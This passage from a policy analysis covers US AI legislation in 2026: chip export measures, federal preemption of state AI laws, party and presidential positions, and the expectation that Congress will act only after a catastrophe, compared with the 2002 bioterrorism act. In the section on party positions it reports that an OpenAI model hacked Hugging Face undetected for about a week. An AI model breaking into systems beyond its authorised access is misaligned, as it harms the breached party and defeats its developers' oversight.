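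The chip measures could slow Chinese developers, some of whom publish models that anyone can download, but would not affect an attacker who uses an American chatbot. No news report listed model testing or DNA screening among the additions, but the text was not yet public on 4 December, so an aide should search it for both when it is published.

Scott's role also shows that committee chairs remain involved when a provision is attached to another bill. Negotiators generally want the consent of the chair whose committee would have handled the subject, so a hostile Commerce chair could probably keep S. 3741 out. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got negotiators to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Because the bargaining is private, a sponsor whose provision is removed this way may never learn who objected.

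Democrats will control the next defence bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Adam Smith and Jack Reed are in line to chair the two Armed Services committees. But Congress usually finishes the bill in December, so a sponsor who waits for it may not have a law until the end of 2027. To meet NTI's earlier target for a screening mandate, Congress would have to pass the mandate on its own or attach it to another bill, such as a spending bill.

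### Preemption of state laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Developers want it because they sell the same model in every state and would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Opponents reply that Congress has written no rules to replace the ones it would remove. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and no federal law does.

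In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. They chose that bill because a special budget procedure let it pass the Senate with a simple majority. But on 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again with the defence bill that autumn. MeriTalk reported that the final text left out preemption of state AI laws, which Trump supported, after strong resistance from both parties.

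The administration has since tried to override state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its main moves:

- On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money.
- On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
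- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override state laws that conflict with them, and gave Colorado's AI Act as an example.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law this way. It has a good case against the order and the framework, since neither is a statute. The commission's theory relies on existing statutes, so a court would have to decide how far those statutes reach. But a lawsuit can change a state's policy without a ruling. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had decided the suits xAI and the Justice Department brought against it.

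The wording of a preemption clause determines how much state law survives. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while one state allows 3 days and another allows 30. If the federal rule is a ceiling, developers can ignore the 3-day rule. If it is a floor, the 3-day rule still applies, and the federal 15-day deadline replaces the 30-day one. The July FRONTIER Act was close to a ceiling on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, where it barred states from adding new duties for developers. Representative Lori Trahan's revision makes the federal rules a floor.

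A federal floor can be hard to apply because it may be unclear whether the state or federal law protects people better. For example, a state law might require reports within 3 days but cover only half as many kinds of incident as the federal law. Congress could avoid years of litigation by telling courts to compare the laws duty by duty and by naming the state laws it means to keep.

Hashim and colleagues call it a remarkable shift that none of the three newest bills (FRONTIER as revised, MONITOR and SAFE) preempts stronger state laws. Politics explains much of the shift. Sponsors saw the moratorium lose 99–1, and Democrats, who will control the House, won six more governorships in November, so they have more state policy to protect.

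But preemption is also what the industry most wants from a federal law, and sponsors who give it up have less to offer the Republicans they need. Jay Obernolte, for one, has not joined Trahan's revision. One possible bargain is to preempt a state duty only once an equivalent federal duty is in force. That would matter most for a bill whose duties start after a long delay, such as the 18 months in SAFE.

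### Where the parties and the president stand

On 16 September, ten House members published a letter to Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries calling for the House to take up AI legislation "immediately". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported that Don Beyer led the effort, joined by six other Democrats and three Republicans: Obernolte, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Scott Franklin of Florida. The members argued that Congress could not rely on companies' own testing and reporting, because OpenAI had not noticed for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. Johnson had already cancelled the next day's votes, and the House left for a recess that ran through the election.

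The letter shows that some members of both parties want a law, but not that they agree on one. It cited dozens of bipartisan bills but did not make the House choose among them. Some of its signatories have since joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members, including Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The caucus plans to help write bills and to investigate AI malfunctions quickly, but it cannot send a bill to the floor.

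Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" on social media two days before the letter came out. Yet in June his administration had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. His views could change, but he seems to object less to restraints he can apply himself than to general rules. He might therefore be more willing to sign a bill that has models tested by the NSA, which he controls, than one that limits his discretion.

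Republicans in Congress also find it easier to restrict China than American developers. Johnson refused to keep the House in session for AI safeguards in September but supported adding chip controls to the defence bill in November. In the Senate, Bernie Moreno has attacked Anthropic's warnings as alarmist. Four other Republican senators, Josh Hawley, Grassley, John Thune and Ted Cruz, have each sponsored or helped to draft a bill on AI's dangers. None of them was up for election this year, and Democrats need exactly four Republicans to end debate. But the four senators' bills differ, and one who votes for whistleblower protection may not vote for licensing.

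Republicans lost many seats in the House, so an aide should check which Republican co-sponsors are returning before counting their votes. Moran has argued that Republicans need to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, which gives him some support. But the question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been angry about electricity bills and have no opinion on pathogens.

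Maggie Hassan, chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, plans hearings with experts on the weaknesses of AI systems. She told NHPR that she wants to ban the release of models without proven safeguards and wants companies to tell law enforcement about attempts at dangerous manipulation. She can call the hearings herself, but a ban on releases would probably go to the Commerce Committee, which may be why she talks of working with other committees on a comprehensive package.

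Some Democrats want to avoid such disputes by creating a special committee on AI. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select committee, but Semafor reported in November that incoming House chairs had lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee and then lost the leadership race to Schumer, who hasn't taken a position.

### The expectation that Congress will act only after a disaster

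Many people in the industry expect these obstacles to hold until there is a catastrophe. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, an Axios article of 9 October, that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been planning privately for the public and political revolt that would follow. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027.

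An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios but said the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Curi also reported that many top AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable. The two statements are compatible, because a company can run an exercise without taking a position on whether the event will happen. Her sources' forecast is an opinion, with no published probability or method behind it.

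She reports that executives thought regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but wanted to shape the laws that leaders would turn to after a first catastrophe. Much of their planning consisted of educating members of Congress. A committee could ask each company now for any bill text or policy proposal it has prepared for use after a catastrophe. Members would then have time to read it and consult critics, instead of first seeing it in the week after an attack.

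The chip measures are evidence that Congress can act without a disaster. They had been stuck for months when the *New York Times* reported on 29 October that Nvidia's chief executive had a close relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Five weeks later, the last negotiator had signed off on them. A scandal was enough to move the bills, although they already had support in both parties and targeted a foreign adversary. The Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, led to letters, hearings and new bills, but no law within five months.

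The anthrax attacks of 2001 are a closer precedent for what might follow a deadly attack. That September and October, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. On 12 June 2002, about eight months after the first death, President George W. Bush signed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act. The House had approved the final text 425–1 and the Senate 98–0.

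Since 1996, laboratories had been required to register if they shipped or received certain dangerous pathogens, but not if they only kept them, so the government had no full list of who held anthrax. The 2002 act required everyone holding a listed pathogen or toxin to register, and the FBI to vet the people who handled it. The act also paid for drug stockpiles and hospital preparedness, and required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess how vulnerable they were to attack.

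The House passed its first version of the 2002 Bioterrorism Act in December 2001, one day after its sponsors introduced it. Congress could move that fast partly because members had already worked on the subject, including in a 2000 law on public health emergencies. The anthrax attack had also closed a Senate office building, and few AI incidents would affect legislators so directly.

Critics find three main faults with the controls on pathogens. One is that they were poorly suited to preventing the attack. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an Army laboratory scientist who was authorized to work with anthrax and kept his access for years after the act passed. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. But if the FBI was right, registration and background checks would not have stopped him.

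The controls may also have made useful research more expensive. Dias and colleagues, in a 2010 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, found that research on anthrax and Ebola grew after 2002, but each published paper cost roughly two to five times as much in US research funding. Some of the higher cost may reflect the large amount of new funding rather than the rules.

The third complaint is that the act controlled stored samples of listed agents but not their synthesis, a gap Congress has still not closed. In July 2002, a month after Bush signed the act, scientists reported that they had synthesised poliovirus without a stored sample.

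The precedent therefore suggests that Congress can act almost unanimously after an attack, but that the resulting law may address that attack imperfectly and do little about the next one. If the first AI disaster is a blackout, members will probably write a law about computer networks and may leave biological threats for later. A Democratic aide told Curi that the parties had also cooperated during COVID and the 2008 financial crisis. In 2008 Congress approved money for the banks within weeks, but it did not pass the main law regulating them, the Dodd–Frank Act, until July 2010.

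Committees can finish separate bills for cyber and biological attacks now, so that staff don't have to draft them in a panic. They could also give any emergency law an expiry date, which would force members to vote again once investigators know more. Choosing the date would be difficult, since the FBI took almost seven years to name its anthrax suspect.
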